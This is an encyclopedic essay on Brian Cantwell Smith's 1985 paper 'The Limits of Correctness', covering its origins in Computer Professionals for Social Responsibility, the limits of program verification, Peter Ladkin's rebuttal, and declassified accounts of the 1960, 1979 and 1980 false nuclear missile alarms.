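# Brian Cantwell Smith's "The Limits of Correctness" (1985) and nuclear command systems

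## Smith, his fellow critics and the origins of the paper

Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) is a nine-page paper about what computer scientists establish when they prove a program "correct". Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, argued that such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree, the program and a written statement of what it should do. The proof does not show that either description fits the world, and in his view no existing theory dealt with that question. His main examples are the computers that warn of nuclear attack and those that might one day order a launch.

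Smith wrote the paper as a talk for physicians, for the Symposium on Unintentional Nuclear War at the fifth congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, held in Budapest from 28 June to 1 July 1985. The audience probably explains why the paper is easy to follow. Smith opens with the story of an American warning station in Greenland that mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack in 1960. He promises reasons "that anyone can understand", and uses refrigerators, traffic lights and milk rounds as examples, with hardly any mathematics.

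The talk appeared in *Computers and Society*, a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists. The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, dates that issue to December 1985. Stanford University's Center for the Study of Language and Information also issued the paper as a report, which bibliographies usually list as CSLI-85-36. Two anthologies reprinted it: *Computerization and Controversy* and, in 1993, *Program Verification: Fundamental Issues in Computer Science*, edited by Timothy Colburn, James Fetzer and Terry Rankin. The 1993 volume prints the paper under the longer title "Limits of Correctness in Computers", so a citation of "Smith 1993" may well refer to the Budapest talk.

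Smith was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), but the association seems not to have been involved in publishing the paper. The first page lists CPSR, with its post-office box address, as one of his three affiliations, alongside Xerox and Stanford, and Smith holds the copyright.

### Proving a program correct

Programmers usually check whether a program works by running it, but they can't try every input. From the 1960s, some computer scientists sought a stronger method in program verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. The specification formally states what the program must do, without saying how. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification might require one delivery at each store over the shortest possible total distance. The program has to supply the route: four blocks north, turn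 right, stop at the grocery on the corner, and so on. A proof of correctness then shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

Smith traces the idea to three papers, by John McCarthy (1963), Peter Naur (1966) and Robert Floyd (1967). Naur and Floyd worked out a method of attaching a claim to a program and showing that it stays true as the program runs. For a program that adds up a list of numbers one at a time, the claim could be that the running total equals the sum of the numbers read so far. The claim holds at the start, when the total is zero and the program has read nothing. If it holds before a step, it also holds after that step, because the program reads one more number and adds it to the total. So it holds at the end, when the program has read the whole list. This argument covers every possible list, which no amount of testing could do.

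In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare called programming "an exact science", because in principle every consequence of running a program in a given environment should be deducible from its text. But by Smith's account, verifiers in 1985 could handle programs of only up to several hundred lines. The field is now usually called formal verification, which Bernardi (2025) defines as validating software by unambiguous reasoning on rigorous mathematical models of the thing under study. Smith's argument centers on the use of such models.

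Smith says the US Defense Department had spent "many millions of dollars" on verification over the previous ten years, but he does not say why. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997), in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, trace the military's interest in computer security to the time-sharing systems of the 1960s. Many people used one machine at once, so a user without clearance might get at secret files. Designers hoped to put the protection into a small core of the system, the "security kernel", and verification offered a way to prove properties of this kernel.

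Rules about who may read which file concern things inside the machine, and designers can state them fairly completely. But whether a radar echo is a missile depends on things outside the machine. Smith asks what a proof of correctness would have been worth for a warning system. He never says that anyone had verified one, and he notes that the 1960 system had no such proof.

### Star Wars and launch on warning

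In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, soon nicknamed Star Wars. The United States spent $22 billion on it over eight years, and contemporary estimates for the whole system ran from $400 billion to $800 billion, according to Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. Computers would have had to coordinate the defence faster than any human staff could. Smith cites an estimate that the system would need at least ten million lines of code.

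Launch on warning is a different policy, under which a country fires its missiles when it receives a report of attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false report could start a war. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so people have only minutes to check the report and decide whether to fire.

Smith somewhat blurs the distinction between automating a nuclear strike and automating defensive weapons. He told the physicians that in systems then being proposed "computers will make launching decisions in a matter of seconds", but he cites no document for this. The official statements that he and two colleagues had collected a year earlier are about firing defensive weapons at missiles in flight, which is less frightening to automate than a nuclear strike (though a mistaken firing might still have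 provoked one). This difference affects how urgent his example is, but not his reasoning about proofs.

### From a mailing list to an association

By the time of the Budapest talk, Smith had been working on these questions with others for about three years. In October 1981 Severo Ornstein, an engineer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), sent his colleagues a message about the risk of nuclear war and announced an electronic discussion group. Ornstein (2019) recalls in *Computing in the Middle Ages* that statements by Alexander Haig had alarmed him. Haig was Secretary of State, though Ornstein mistakenly places him at the Defense Department. Ornstein knew military computing first-hand from working on SAGE, the American air defence system, early in his career.

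Researchers and students from Stanford joined in. The group chose its name at a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, and in early 1983 it registered as a non-profit organisation, opened an office and started a newsletter. CPSR is a little older than Star Wars, which later became its best-known cause. The founders modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear war in their professional capacity, and copied its system of local chapters. When Smith spoke in Budapest, he was addressing doctors, whose example his own group had followed.

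The members disagreed about whether computer professionals should say that the military use of computing was wrong, or only that it would not work. According to Finn and DuPont, the question came up repeatedly in internal discussions, which Lucy Suchman, another PARC researcher, often led. The members' expertise gave them a standing on technical matters that they lacked on moral ones. The group's non-profit status also kept it from lobbying for particular laws and confined it mostly to education.

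Finn and DuPont report that Smith strongly favoured technical arguments, above all arguments about the limits of computing. They cite the 1993 reprint of *The Limits of Correctness*, which contains nothing about CPSR's strategy. They had also interviewed him in 2018, but on the evidence they cite, they seem to have inferred his position in the dispute from how he argued. The inference is plausible, but Smith did not argue only in technical terms. The general statement he circulated for the group in October 1982 is openly moral in tone. Its signatories "deplore" the use of their skills for weapons that "contribute less to our security than to our common peril". In the Budapest talk, he describes the word "correctness" as "between misleading and immoral".

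A purely technical objection to a weapon lapses when engineers fix the fault, which is awkward for people who also oppose the weapon on other grounds. Smith looked for a fault that engineering could not fix.

### The assessment of Strategic Computing

He first did so in print over artificial intelligence. On 28 October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of American computer science, issued a plan called Strategic Computing. Under the plan, DARPA would spend $600 million over five years on faster hardware and AI, with three showpieces: a self-guiding vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman responded for CPSR with "Strategic Computing: An Assessment", dated 21 June 1984. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published their critique that year, and *Computers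 and People* and *Cybernetic* reprinted the assessment in 1985.

The three critics began with the plan's own reasoning. According to the plan, faster battles force commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers are too inflexible for the confusion of war, so commanders must fall back on people. People cannot keep up without computers, so the military needs much cleverer ones. DARPA's planners extended this argument to defence against nuclear missiles, where they expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. The critics accepted that war was becoming faster and less predictable, but denied that this meant anyone could automate judgement. They also allowed that, in some circumstances, neither computers nor humans might be able to make reliable decisions.

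Their central point was that a computer can fail without anything breaking. It carries out its instructions exactly, but its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet, and in an unforeseen one those instructions may not produce what they meant. The AI of the day, known as "expert systems", consisted of rules that programmers had written in advance. Such systems coped well with new combinations of familiar elements but badly with new kinds of element. The 1960 warning system had no category for the moon, so it sorted the moon into one of the categories it had. Another example was a protective relay in Ontario that worked exactly as its designers had intended in 1965 and set off a power failure across 80,000 square miles of the north-eastern United States.

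The critics concluded from this that designers could not make a nuclear command system reliable in the usual way, by running it for a long time in the conditions it was built for and correcting faults as they appeared. Simulation could not replace that experience, they argued, because the people who build the simulator share the assumptions of the people who built the system. They thought adding a human operator would help less than one might hope, since designers did not yet know how to combine people and large systems reliably.

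The assessment also quotes a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984, where officials conceded that attacking Soviet rockets in the first phase of flight might leave the White House no time to make a decision. When Senator Joseph Biden suggested that the President might make a mistake, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." The three critics saw this remark as an example of what happens when policy makers take AI researchers' promises literally.

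Finn and DuPont note that Strategic Computing had wide support among computer scientists, including some of the critics' colleagues at PARC, who saw it as the means to transform research for a generation. Parts of the critique are now dated. The critics thought common sense was far beyond computers, and their example was a sentence about a city council that refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence", where a listener knows at once who "they" are. Present-day language models, which learn from text instead of following hand-written rules, handle such sentences easily. The argument about testing has held up better, because it rests on what designers can foresee and try out, however they build the system.

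### Did Smith turn from builder to critic?

Smith (1950–2025) earned his degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 1982 doctoral dissertation, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, introduced what programmers now call reflection, in which a program contains a representation of its own operation that it can inspect and change while running. He then worked at PARC and at Stanford, where he helped found the Center for the Study of Language and Information.

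Smith was already active in CPSR in 1982, the year of his dissertation, so the dates do not support reading the Budapest talk as the work of a programming language designer who had lost faith and become a critic. The good evidence for his early activity is that he sent round CPSR's general statement on 6 October that year, although the statement is weak evidence of his private opinions because the members had debated its wording at length. He also continued his technical work, later proposing a general theory of how representations correspond to what they represent, from the symbols of a programming language to situations in the real world.

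If Smith had changed his mind, there would be other traces, such as a statement that he had once believed in verification, or in military AI, and no longer did. Neither the 1984 assessment nor the 1985 paper contains such a statement, and Finn and DuPont report none from their interview. Both texts praise the technology whose use they criticise. In 1984 Smith and his co-authors called AI powerful and important, and in 1985 he called verification useful in its place. Finn and DuPont say, based partly on the interview, that computer scientists knew PARC as a place to work without pressure to seek DARPA's money. That may have been part of what attracted Smith, but they do not say so.

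The intellectual link between the dissertation and the talk is also a reconstruction, since Smith does not draw the connection in 1985 or cite his dissertation. A reflective program has to represent itself accurately, and its designer controls the program, whereas a warning system has to represent the sky, which its designer does not control. Someone who had spent years on the easier case would be well placed to notice what is missing in the harder one.

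The documents do show that the criticism developed. The 1984 assessment already included the moonrise, the impossibility of a realistic test and the weakness of simulation. In Budapest, Smith used these points against a new target, the proof of correctness, and gave them a common explanation. He argued that every program relies on a model, a simplified picture of the world, and so does the specification against which the verifier checks it. The moonrise had exposed a gap between model and world, which he now called the "model-world relationship", and he complained that his own discipline had no theory of it.

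## What a proof of correctness proves and what it leaves out

Smith's argument begins with how people build computer systems. The designers of a machine that gives drugs to patients must first decide which facts about a patient to consider. They might choose weight, age and sex, and assume that the body absorbs the drug at a rate proportional to weight. This simplified picture is the model. Programmers then write it into the machine as rules and data, which Smith calls representations, and the machine operates on those. Toaster designers also use models, but they don't put a description of the model inside the toaster.

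Every model leaves things out. The drug model ignores the patient's taste in music, which is harmless, but traffic lights that detect cars by their metal tend to miss bicycles, which contain too little iron. Smith once saw the cross-light turn green while a slow tractor was only halfway across the junction. He argues that thinking and computing have to be partial to work at all, because anyone who tried to take in everything about a situation would never act. He therefore doesn't attribute such omissions to carelessness.

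Actions are not partial. When the machine injects the drug, it acts on the whole person, including everything the model omits. Smith reminds theorists who treat computers as pure mathematics that "we plug them in". Acting can also show how good the model was. A factory robot that reaches for a wheel can use force sensors to check whether the wheel's position matches its model. But this only helps if the robot, or its owner, can recover from a mistake.

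### Program, model and world

Smith drew a diagram with the computer or program on the left, the model in the middle and the real world on the right. He compared the model to a pair of glasses through which the computer looks at the world.

Logicians have a precise theory of the link between program and model. This theory, called model theory, defines what makes a sentence true in a given mathematical structure. For example, "every number has a larger one" is true in the structure of the positive whole numbers but false in the structure that contains only the numbers from 1 to 10. Program verification grew out of this tradition. A verifier can prove how a program will behave in a structure that represents traffic, but model theory can't establish whether that structure resembles real traffic. Smith's main point is that "we have no theory" of this relationship between model and world.

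Smith gives several reasons why, in 1985, there was no theory of how models relate to the world. One is that logicians developed their techniques largely for mathematics, where the subject matter already consists of abstract structures, so the question of whether a model fits its subject hardly comes up. Another is that nobody agreed on what such a theory would look like, or even whether it could be a formal one. He does not claim that such a theory is impossible.

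### A proven program with the wrong answer

Smith uses a program that splits a number C into two factors to show what can go wrong even with a valid proof. The programmer specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer then writes the program, proves that it meets the specification and tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14. It returns 1 and C for every C, and the proof is sound because 1 × C = C. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and C but forgot to include that in the specification.

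The obvious repair is to add that A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1. The program may now return −1 and −14, whose product is also 14. Smith leaves the example there, but the repaired specification has another fault. If C is a prime number such as 13, the only whole-number answer it allows is −1 and −13. If negative numbers are also ruled out, no program can meet the specification for primes, and whoever writes the specification has to decide what should happen when C is prime. Trying to prove the program correct would at least expose this last mistake, because the proof would fail. It would not expose a specification that is too weak in the same way, since such a specification is easier to satisfy than the right one.

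Programmers still make this kind of mistake. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a verified sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. The paper also offers a partial remedy, a tool that compares the requirement with a language model's plain-English restatement of the specification. The model hasn't seen the requirement, so the intended meaning can't influence the restatement. That should help with the empty list. But people leave many requirements unstated, and the tool can't check a specification against those.

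### The refrigerator contract

Smith illustrates this with a purchaser who orders refrigerators from an outside supplier and wants a contract so precise that any product meeting it will do. The first draft requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts, a manufacturing cost below $100 and a volume of half a cubic metre. A cool plastic bag might qualify, as might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or one that throws out projectiles when someone opens the door. The purchaser can add a clause to rule out each of these, but a refrigerator needs hundreds of other properties, and people notice most of them only when they are missing.

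The same contract also excludes good refrigerators. If a customer runs a toaster inside one, or unplugs it, the temperature will leave the permitted range. Nobody would blame the supplier for that, or for a refrigerator that failed in outer space. So the contract has to describe proper use, which means describing the kitchen and the customer as well as the appliance. Ordinary contracts work because their readers fill the gaps with common sense, but a formal proof can rest only on what someone has written into the formulas.

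Smith says that a complete list is "in general" impossible. The example does not strictly prove this, but it makes it plausible that even a careful designer working on a familiar object would leave something out. The moonrise alarm of 1960 came from an omission of this kind, and Smith saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed it.

### Relative consistency

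A proof of correctness shows only that a program and its specification agree. If the proof fails, the verifier has no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Specifications tend to be extremely complex and just as prone to error as programs, and in practice people adjust both until they agree. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and speak of "relative consistency" instead. A general or senator who hears that a system is correct will naturally assume that it does the right thing.

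Hardware specialists have described verification in much the same way. Joseph Goguen's textbook *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) credits Avra Cohn, who worked on verifying computer chips, with the point that verification relates a mathematical abstraction of the chip to a mathematical abstraction of what its designers intended.

Smith still thought proofs very useful. To construct one, programmers have to state their model explicitly and completely, and many simple bugs come from being vague about the model. A programmer who had to spell out what counts as a factor might well have noticed the fault in the factoring program while constructing the proof, even though the finished proof does not reveal it.

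### Four problems that Smith put aside

Before turning to models, Smith listed four other problems with correctness that he did not plan to pursue: complexity, human interaction, levels of failure, and whose intention counts. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Ladkin answered all four before attacking Smith's main argument.

On complexity, Smith contrasted the short programs that verifiers could then handle with the millions of lines that SDI would need. He also cited a Pentagon advisory panel, which in December 1984 put the gap between laboratory systems and military needs at nine orders of magnitude in computing power. Ladkin knew of no good argument that very large programs could never be proved correct, and remained agnostic. Later progress supports his caution: according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading AI models of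 late 2025 "crossed a threshold" in formal proof. A language model can keep proposing proof steps while a conventional checker rejects the bad ones. But the checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification, so AI has eased the problem of complexity without solving the one in the factoring example.

Designers must choose between excluding people, which makes a system more predictable, and including them so that someone can correct the machine. At Three Mile Island, the American nuclear power station that had a serious accident in 1979, the design left considerable room for the operators to intervene, and they took the wrong actions. Designers can avoid this dilemma by specifying only how the machine responds to its operators. But Smith objects that they then prove that the system will raise the voltage on a wire by three volts, when they wanted to know that it will launch a missile only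 if the attack is real.

Ladkin replies that the specification can be a conditional statement that if the operators do what their own specification requires, the system and its surroundings will satisfy a given condition. Such a statement is fully rigorous, and he had written parts of the flight crew's manual for the Airbus A320 in formal terms. He admits that it is harder to guarantee that the operators will do their part. This approach probably suits a pilot's manual better than the job of a warning officer, who sometimes has to doubt the machine for reasons nobody listed in advance.

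Systems can also fail at different levels. A hospital's beams may collapse, its operating room door may be too narrow for a bed, or it may stand in the middle of a wood where no patient can reach it. In a computer, the chips may work while the software does the wrong thing. Smith says that we do not know what all the relevant levels are. Ladkin thinks we do, and he counts three parts: the requirements, the hardware, and between them the "middleware", which consists of the software and the logical design of the hardware.

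Proofs do not apply to physical components, but Ladkin offers a way to account for their failures. Suppose a verifier has proved that the system will satisfy condition P as long as the hardware works. The verifier can then assert, without qualification, that either the hardware has failed or P holds. This is useful in practice because, if P turns out not to hold, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer.

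The last of the four problems is whose intention counts. Smith imagines that the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between two and four volts on a wire. The program may do exactly what the technician intended. For middleware, Ladkin defines correctness as a relation between a program and its specification. Smith calls this relative consistency, so here they differ mostly over the word "correctness". Ladkin treats intention as part of the requirements, and calls these "the logical weak point". Smith's chain has no single user to ask whether the specification is right. The problem is hard even when there is one, because, as *Intent Formalization* (2026) points out, the intention exists only with the user,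 and so only the user can settle the question.

### Ladkin's rebuttal

Smith asked whether we could sleep more easily if the computers in nuclear weapons systems were all proven correct, and answered no. Ladkin would sleep more easily, because a valid proof that a system is correct means, by definition, that it is correct. He recognises that Smith means something different, that a proven program may not do what people intend. But he says almost everybody in software engineering already accepts this, including the people who work on verification. He disputes the explanation that Smith builds on it.

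According to Ladkin, Smith uses the word "model" for two different things. A tenth-scale aircraft in a wind tunnel is a facsimile, a separate object that shares some properties with the real aircraft and lacks others. The imitation patient in the drug system is also a facsimile, and it makes sense to worry about how well it matches a real patient. An abstraction describes some features of a thing and omits the rest. For example, "My jacket is red" can be true even though it doesn't mention the pockets.

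Ladkin also draws on the philosopher Penelope Maddy, who holds that a person looking at a bowl of five oranges directly perceives a set with five members. On that view the number is in the bowl, and a calculation about the number is a calculation about the oranges. Ladkin's argument doesn't depend on Maddy being right, because even people who disagree with her can sensibly ask whether the number five is part of the bowl of oranges, whereas nobody would ask whether the wind-tunnel model is part of the aircraft. Ladkin objects that Smith gives no argument for his claim that every act of conceptualisation does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject.

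Ladkin grants that every system rests on a model if "model" covers both facsimiles and abstractions, but he calls this "uninterestingly true". To show that verification must always fall short, Smith would need every system to rest on a facsimile, or at least on an approximation. Ladkin finds no facsimile behind an ordinary specification, which is a logical formula and does not imitate anything. The structures of model theory cannot serve as the facsimile either, since a good specification normally fits a great many of them. A bank's payment system, for example, has to work whichever customers use it and in whatever order. One can also read "for all x" as covering everything there is, and the formula is then simply true or false of the world.

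Ladkin's most ambitious argument comes from the history of philosophy. On a common reading, John Locke held that objects cause ideas in our minds and that we perceive only those ideas. George Berkeley objected that we could then never check whether an idea resembled its object. For all we knew, a coffee cup might be causing the idea of a cauliflower. Ladkin applies this objection to models. If programmers could reach the world only through facsimiles, they could not tell whether a facsimile was any good. If they can tell, they have some direct access to the world, and they may sometimes be able to describe it directly in the specification, without a facsimile.

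So Ladkin concludes that people can prove some systems correct in the full sense. A trivial example is a system whose requirement is a logical truth, which any behaviour would satisfy. A more useful example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers. Its requirement is mathematical, and the clause about failed hardware covers chip failures.

Ladkin does not extend this to the systems that worried Smith. He concedes that with a drug dispenser or a missile early warning system, the match between what users intend and what the system does "may not be precisely ascertained". He adds that the difficulty is not unique to computers, though it is worse with them because their requirements are harder to establish and people find it harder to work round a bad program than a bad bridge.

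### What survives

Smith does not appear to have answered Ladkin in print. His 1985 text contains part of an answer, and later writers supply more.

Ladkin is right about the universal claim, because some programs have purely mathematical requirements. Smith had called the relationship between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. But a program about mathematics can still have a faulty specification, as the factoring program shows. The greatest common divisor is a safe example because mathematicians settled its definition long ago. Ladkin agrees that faults in requirements can be hard to detect even for mathematical programs.

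The argument from Berkeley seems aimed at a position that Smith did not hold, although his comparison with glasses invites it. In Smith's account, people and even robots find out how well their models fit by acting and seeing what happens. He denies that a proof can establish the fit beforehand. Direct access to the world does not remove that difficulty, because even though anyone can look at the moon, the designers of the 1960 system still had to think of it before they built the system.

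Ladkin is also right that leaving something out need not make a description false. "Violence" was the wrong word, and Smith didn't need it, because omission is enough for his argument. "My jacket is red" may be true but useless to someone who needs to know whether the jacket is waterproof. Ladkin (1997) came close to this point a year later, when he argued that an abstraction is always of something and for a purpose. Whether an omission matters then depends on the purpose. A warning system has to distinguish missiles from everything else that might return a radar signal, and nobody has a complete list of those things.

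Writing failures into the specification does not help much here. Designers could extend this technique from the hardware to the surroundings and prove that either the surroundings differ from what they assumed, or the system reports only real attacks. The moonrise alarm would have satisfied that specification, because the surroundings did differ from what the designers assumed. Ladkin acknowledges that no similar technique protects a system against faulty requirements.

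Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses a related tactic that he credits to his colleague Stuart Shapiro. The programmer writes everything relevant about the world into the conditions under which the program is supposed to work. A recipe for hollandaise sauce, for instance, would stipulate that the cook is on Earth, in case eggs and oil don't blend on the Moon. Rapaport thinks this makes success more likely, but calls the result "necessarily partial and incomplete". He adds that nobody can formally prove that something formal is equivalent to something that isn't formal. This limit doesn't affect Ladkin's greatest common divisor example, where the requirement is also formal, but it does apply to missile warning.

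Smith's claim that there is no theory of the model-world relationship looks too strong if it suggests that engineers have no disciplined way to judge a model. Barwise, who thanked Smith for conversations on the subject, held that a model is good if its crucial features correspond to features of the world in the circumstances where people will use it, and that the evidence for this is usually experimental. He thought verification has the same limits as any applied mathematics, and he warned against the "Fallacy of Identification", mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it describes.

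This is probably the better diagnosis, but it depends on someone knowing which features are crucial, and engineers mostly learn that from experience with the system in use. Barwise thought mismatches between model and environment would be especially troublesome in applications such as air traffic control and SDI. Engineers normally respond to a mismatch by revising the model, but he remarked that after a failure in a critical system "we may not be around" to do so.

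## False missile warnings, untestable systems and human judgment

Engineers got several chances to revise the American missile warning system because its best-known failures were false alarms that led nobody to fire. Smith mentions three: a moonrise in 1960, a simulated attack that appeared on live screens in 1979, and a faulty chip in 1980. He relied mostly on press reports and a Senate investigation. The US government has since declassified many of its papers on the alarms, and they change part of each story.

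### The moon over Thule

The moon set off the alarm at the Greenland station, in Thule, on 5 October 1960. In Smith's version, common sense prevailed at a hurried conference. Relations with Moscow were not especially tense, the equipment was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A popular version adds that the computers reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history of the radar network for the Air Defense Command, mentions neither the percentage nor Khrushchev. According to Ray, the moon set off alarm level five, the highest, at the North American air defence headquarters (NORAD) in Colorado. But the computers, which were supposed to work out where each missile would land, produced no impact predictions, so the staff treated the alarm as false. Another official history, from 1975, gives the same account on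 both points and adds that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, also treated the alarm as false. Somebody may well have mentioned Khrushchev, but according to the official accounts, the missing impact predictions were enough for the staff to judge the alarm false.

The radars at Thule scanned the sky with two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. The moon took 20 minutes to rise from the lower beam to the upper one, which is very slow for a missile whose whole flight would last between 33 and 46 minutes.

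This was a failure of the model, as Smith said, and Ray supplies better evidence for that than Smith had. In November 1957, the Air Force required the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. So the planners had listed some natural sources of false alarms, but apparently not the moon. After engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, new false alarms came from vehicles driving near the antennas, from test equipment, and then from satellites and their fragments. Engineers corrected each fault after it appeared in operation.

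Ray also describes a partial remedy: tracking radars, which would follow individual objects and reduce the number of false alarms. They were in the original plan for Thule but had been left out of the first stage of construction because of a spending limit. A second instrument of a different kind can expose an error in the first even if nobody foresaw it. Thule got its first tracking radar the following year.

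Smith adds that an attempt to override the alarm failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Ray mentions cables that fishing trawlers had cut, but as a problem separate from the moonrise. An iceberg could also have cut the cable, and a break would have mattered because Thule's second main route to Colorado did not open until September 1961. But Smith took the detail from press reports and a popular book, and neither official history confirms it.

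### A simulated attack on live screens

Smith's second example was a failure in the setting where people use a computer. He wrote that an operator had mounted a training tape on a machine that happened to take over when the main computer developed a fault. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary, corrects this story. On 9 November 1979 NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that investigators could not reproduce the failure in tests. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

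Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memorandum, which Odom forwarded within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed such contradictions within a minute. Brown wrote that an emergency conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. Ten fighters took off, and the airborne command post from which the President would direct a nuclear war took off without him.

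The corrected story fits Smith's category better than the tape story does. Perhaps no operator made a mistake. The simulation produced a convincing attack, as it should, and the display showed the data it received. A verifier might have proved that each program met its specification without noticing that simulated data could reach the display. NORAD's staff had recognised the danger and asked for a separate computer for tests, but they were refused the money.

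### The chip and the message

The 1980 alarms began in a device that sent NORAD's information to other command posts. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD continuously transmitted a message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A circuit failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

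At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June, SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. According to Brown's account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC later saw 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon saw 220 that had supposedly already landed. The emergency conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers because they received their data by another route, and NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else.

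This was probably the night Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, took a call reporting an all-out Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980, which matches the time of the alarm.

Smith classed the episode as a hardware failure. A chip did fail, but the Pentagon also blamed "faulty message design". Chips eventually fail, and this one could imitate an attack only because the designers had used the attack-warning format for routine checks of the lines. NORAD later removed the missile count from the check message and added software to confirm that each outgoing message matched its input. A verifier could state this property exactly because it concerns data inside the machine. Of Smith's three cases, this is the one where formal methods would most plausibly have helped.

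The reports conflict on whether anyone could reproduce the fault. Hart and Goldwater write that NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to provoke the error and that on 6 June "the mistake was reproduced". Brown's memorandum of 7 June calls that event a recurrence, which a newly installed software check had failed to catch. In July he told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. Perhaps the system failed again in operation, but the chip worked normally when it was later tested. A contractor's analysis still identified the chip as the cause. But a writer at the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) points out that stray 2s do not fully explain the 9,000 missiles that appeared for a few seconds at one command post on 28 May, or the 6 that appeared at the Pentagon on 6 June.

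### Brown's "human safeguards"

Brown wrote on 7 June that the latest incidents had weakened his confidence in the computers, though his confidence in the people was much greater. Six days later, in *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that "human safeguards" would catch every false alert, whatever its cause. He wrote that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer information would lead to an irreversible action.

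He could point to a good record. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) had told Carter of seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. Officers also got plenty of practice. Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in the eighteen months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. But this practice all came in peacetime, when the right answer was always that no attack was under way.

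The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose book *The Limits of Safety* appeared in 1993, thought Brown was too optimistic. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, a false alarm during a serious crisis, or at the same moment as a Soviet missile test, might have led nervous officers to launch bombers or worse. He also saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system. By blaming a 46-cent chip or a person with the wrong tape, officials could avoid learning about those faults and keep believing that the system was foolproof. The timing of the alarms gives him some support. In March 1980 Hartinger reported stringent safeguards against a repeat of the November alarm, and by the end of May a different fault was putting false missiles on the screens.

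The details of the 1980 alarms also make the human contribution look less impressive. Officers recognised the alarms as false mainly because they could compare NORAD's processed data with displays that came straight from satellites and radars. Until the June alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, SAC told him to compare the two sources first under most conditions. On 6 June SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again, although NORAD was already looking for the fault, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. The writer at Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces concludes that a human in the loop guarantees little, because operators tend to follow their checklists even when the evidence points the other way.

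Hart and Goldwater defend SAC's caution. Bombers on the ground would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack, and starting their engines did not commit anyone to war. That is a fair defence of the precaution, but it does not support Brown's claim of "no chance". The record shows that people with independent sensors and several minutes to compare them rejected false alarms in peacetime.

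### Testing, simulation and slower weapons

According to the 1984 assessment, nuclear command systems could not have a long trial in real conditions. Smith later called such a trial in situ testing, and thought a proof of correctness could add to it but never replace it. Such testing has to allow for failure, and a missile defence could be tested this way only in a nuclear war.

A warning system can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is, and Smith does not separate these two failures. Everyday operation tests for false alarms quite well, as the moon, the vehicles and the satellites showed, but it tests for missed attacks much less. Soviet training launches gave the sensors real missiles to detect, but never hundreds at once, and never while warheads were destroying the radars. His argument is therefore strongest against missile defences, which have to work during a war,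 and weaker against a system that only has to avoid false alarms in peacetime.

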